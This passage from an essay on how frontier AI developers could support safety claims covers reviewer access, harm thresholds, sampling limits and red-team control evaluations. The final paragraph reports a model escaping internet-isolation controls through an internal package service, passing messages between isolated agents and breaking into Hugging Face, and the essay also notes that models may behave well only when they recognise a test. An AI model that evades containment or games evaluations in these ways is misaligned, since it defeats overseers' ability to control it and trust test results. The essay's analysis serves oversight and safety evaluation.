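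Other reviews had weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a company's power to veto makes even a published review weaker evidence, because readers can't tell whether the company blocked others. Private leaderboard entries make published scores less informative for the same reason.

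The developers' best reply is that assessors' access is improving quickly. METR could disclose whether its November findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors who will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, with protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

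Secrecy is sometimes necessary. The robot's testers keep their scenarios secret because the tests would be useless otherwise. But the developer doesn't choose what the testers see, and the council can demand the footage. A public body with the power to see everything could provide similar oversight of frontier models without publishing trade secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Anthropic could also do more itself. According to The Next Web, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so by August.

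### Harms without an agreed limit

Frontier developers can also object that nobody has agreed how often a chatbot may flatter someone into a bad decision, or what chance of a catastrophe is tolerable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* acknowledges that the field has no industry standards for setting such limits. The list of hazards is also in dispute. Clymer and colleagues considered only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves out most of the harm that sycophancy could do.

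Developers still need limits, even though none have been agreed. The council had no agreed limit for delivery robots either, and worked one out from the injuries it was prepared to accept. A developer can publish its chosen limit and its reasons, and let others argue that the limit is too high. A published limit is more useful than "sufficiently minimized", which nobody can dispute because it commits the company to nothing specific.

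Safety claims are harder to support when the possible harm is extreme. If a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it is unacceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" eases this problem, because it lets a company stop reducing a risk once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm, so the company could never stop. Somebody still has to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, and a company that would profit from the model is a poor choice to decide this alone.

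### Can anyone sample a chatbot's behaviour?

The hardest objection concerns the sampling. The testers could sample from a list of the town's crossings, but no list exists of what people will ask a chatbot. Some users are also looking for a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, and they can share it once they find it, so a failure that never appeared in a random sample may suddenly become common. Copies of a model are also not independent of each other. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem, and if they shared a fault, they might all have failed together. Finally, a frontier model may recognise an evaluation and behave well for that reason, whereas a robot can't behave well just because it has noticed the test house's attendant.

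For ordinary faults, developers can still test a new model on a sample of past requests. Before staff use a new model outside its sealed environment, OpenAI replays records of earlier work with its coding assistant, Codex, and measures how the new model tends to behave. A similar method could support a claim about the absolute rate of a fault. To show that a model gives dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous advice. Another model would have to do most of the reading, and if it missed half the dangerous answers, finding none would support only a limit of one in 50,000. The claim would also apply only to people who use the new model much as they used the old one.

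Rare catastrophes call for evidence other than samples of what a model chooses to do. A developer can instead show that the model lacks the ability to do harm, even when experts try to elicit that ability. AISI's cyberattack template uses this argument, which works well for weak models. The argument becomes less convincing as models improve, and Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detect gains in capability.

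The alternative is to assume that the model will try to do harm and test whether the safeguards hold. A 2025 sketch by AISI researchers and others considers an AI agent that works inside a company and must not leak its secrets. A team of attackers builds a version of the agent that tries as hard as it can to leak them, and runs it in a copy of the real workplace. The developer then has to argue that the attackers drew out the model's full ability to leak secrets, that the safeguards will work at least as well in the real workplace, and that it has extrapolated cautiously from the results. The safety claim then rests on a worst case that people can try to construct, rather than on an average over unknown requests.

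The result depends on how good the attackers are. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages, used them to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated, and reached the internet through the same service. It then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. This tests the controls more realistically than a fixed list of tests does, but the next model that needs to be contained may be stronger than any of the models on those teams.
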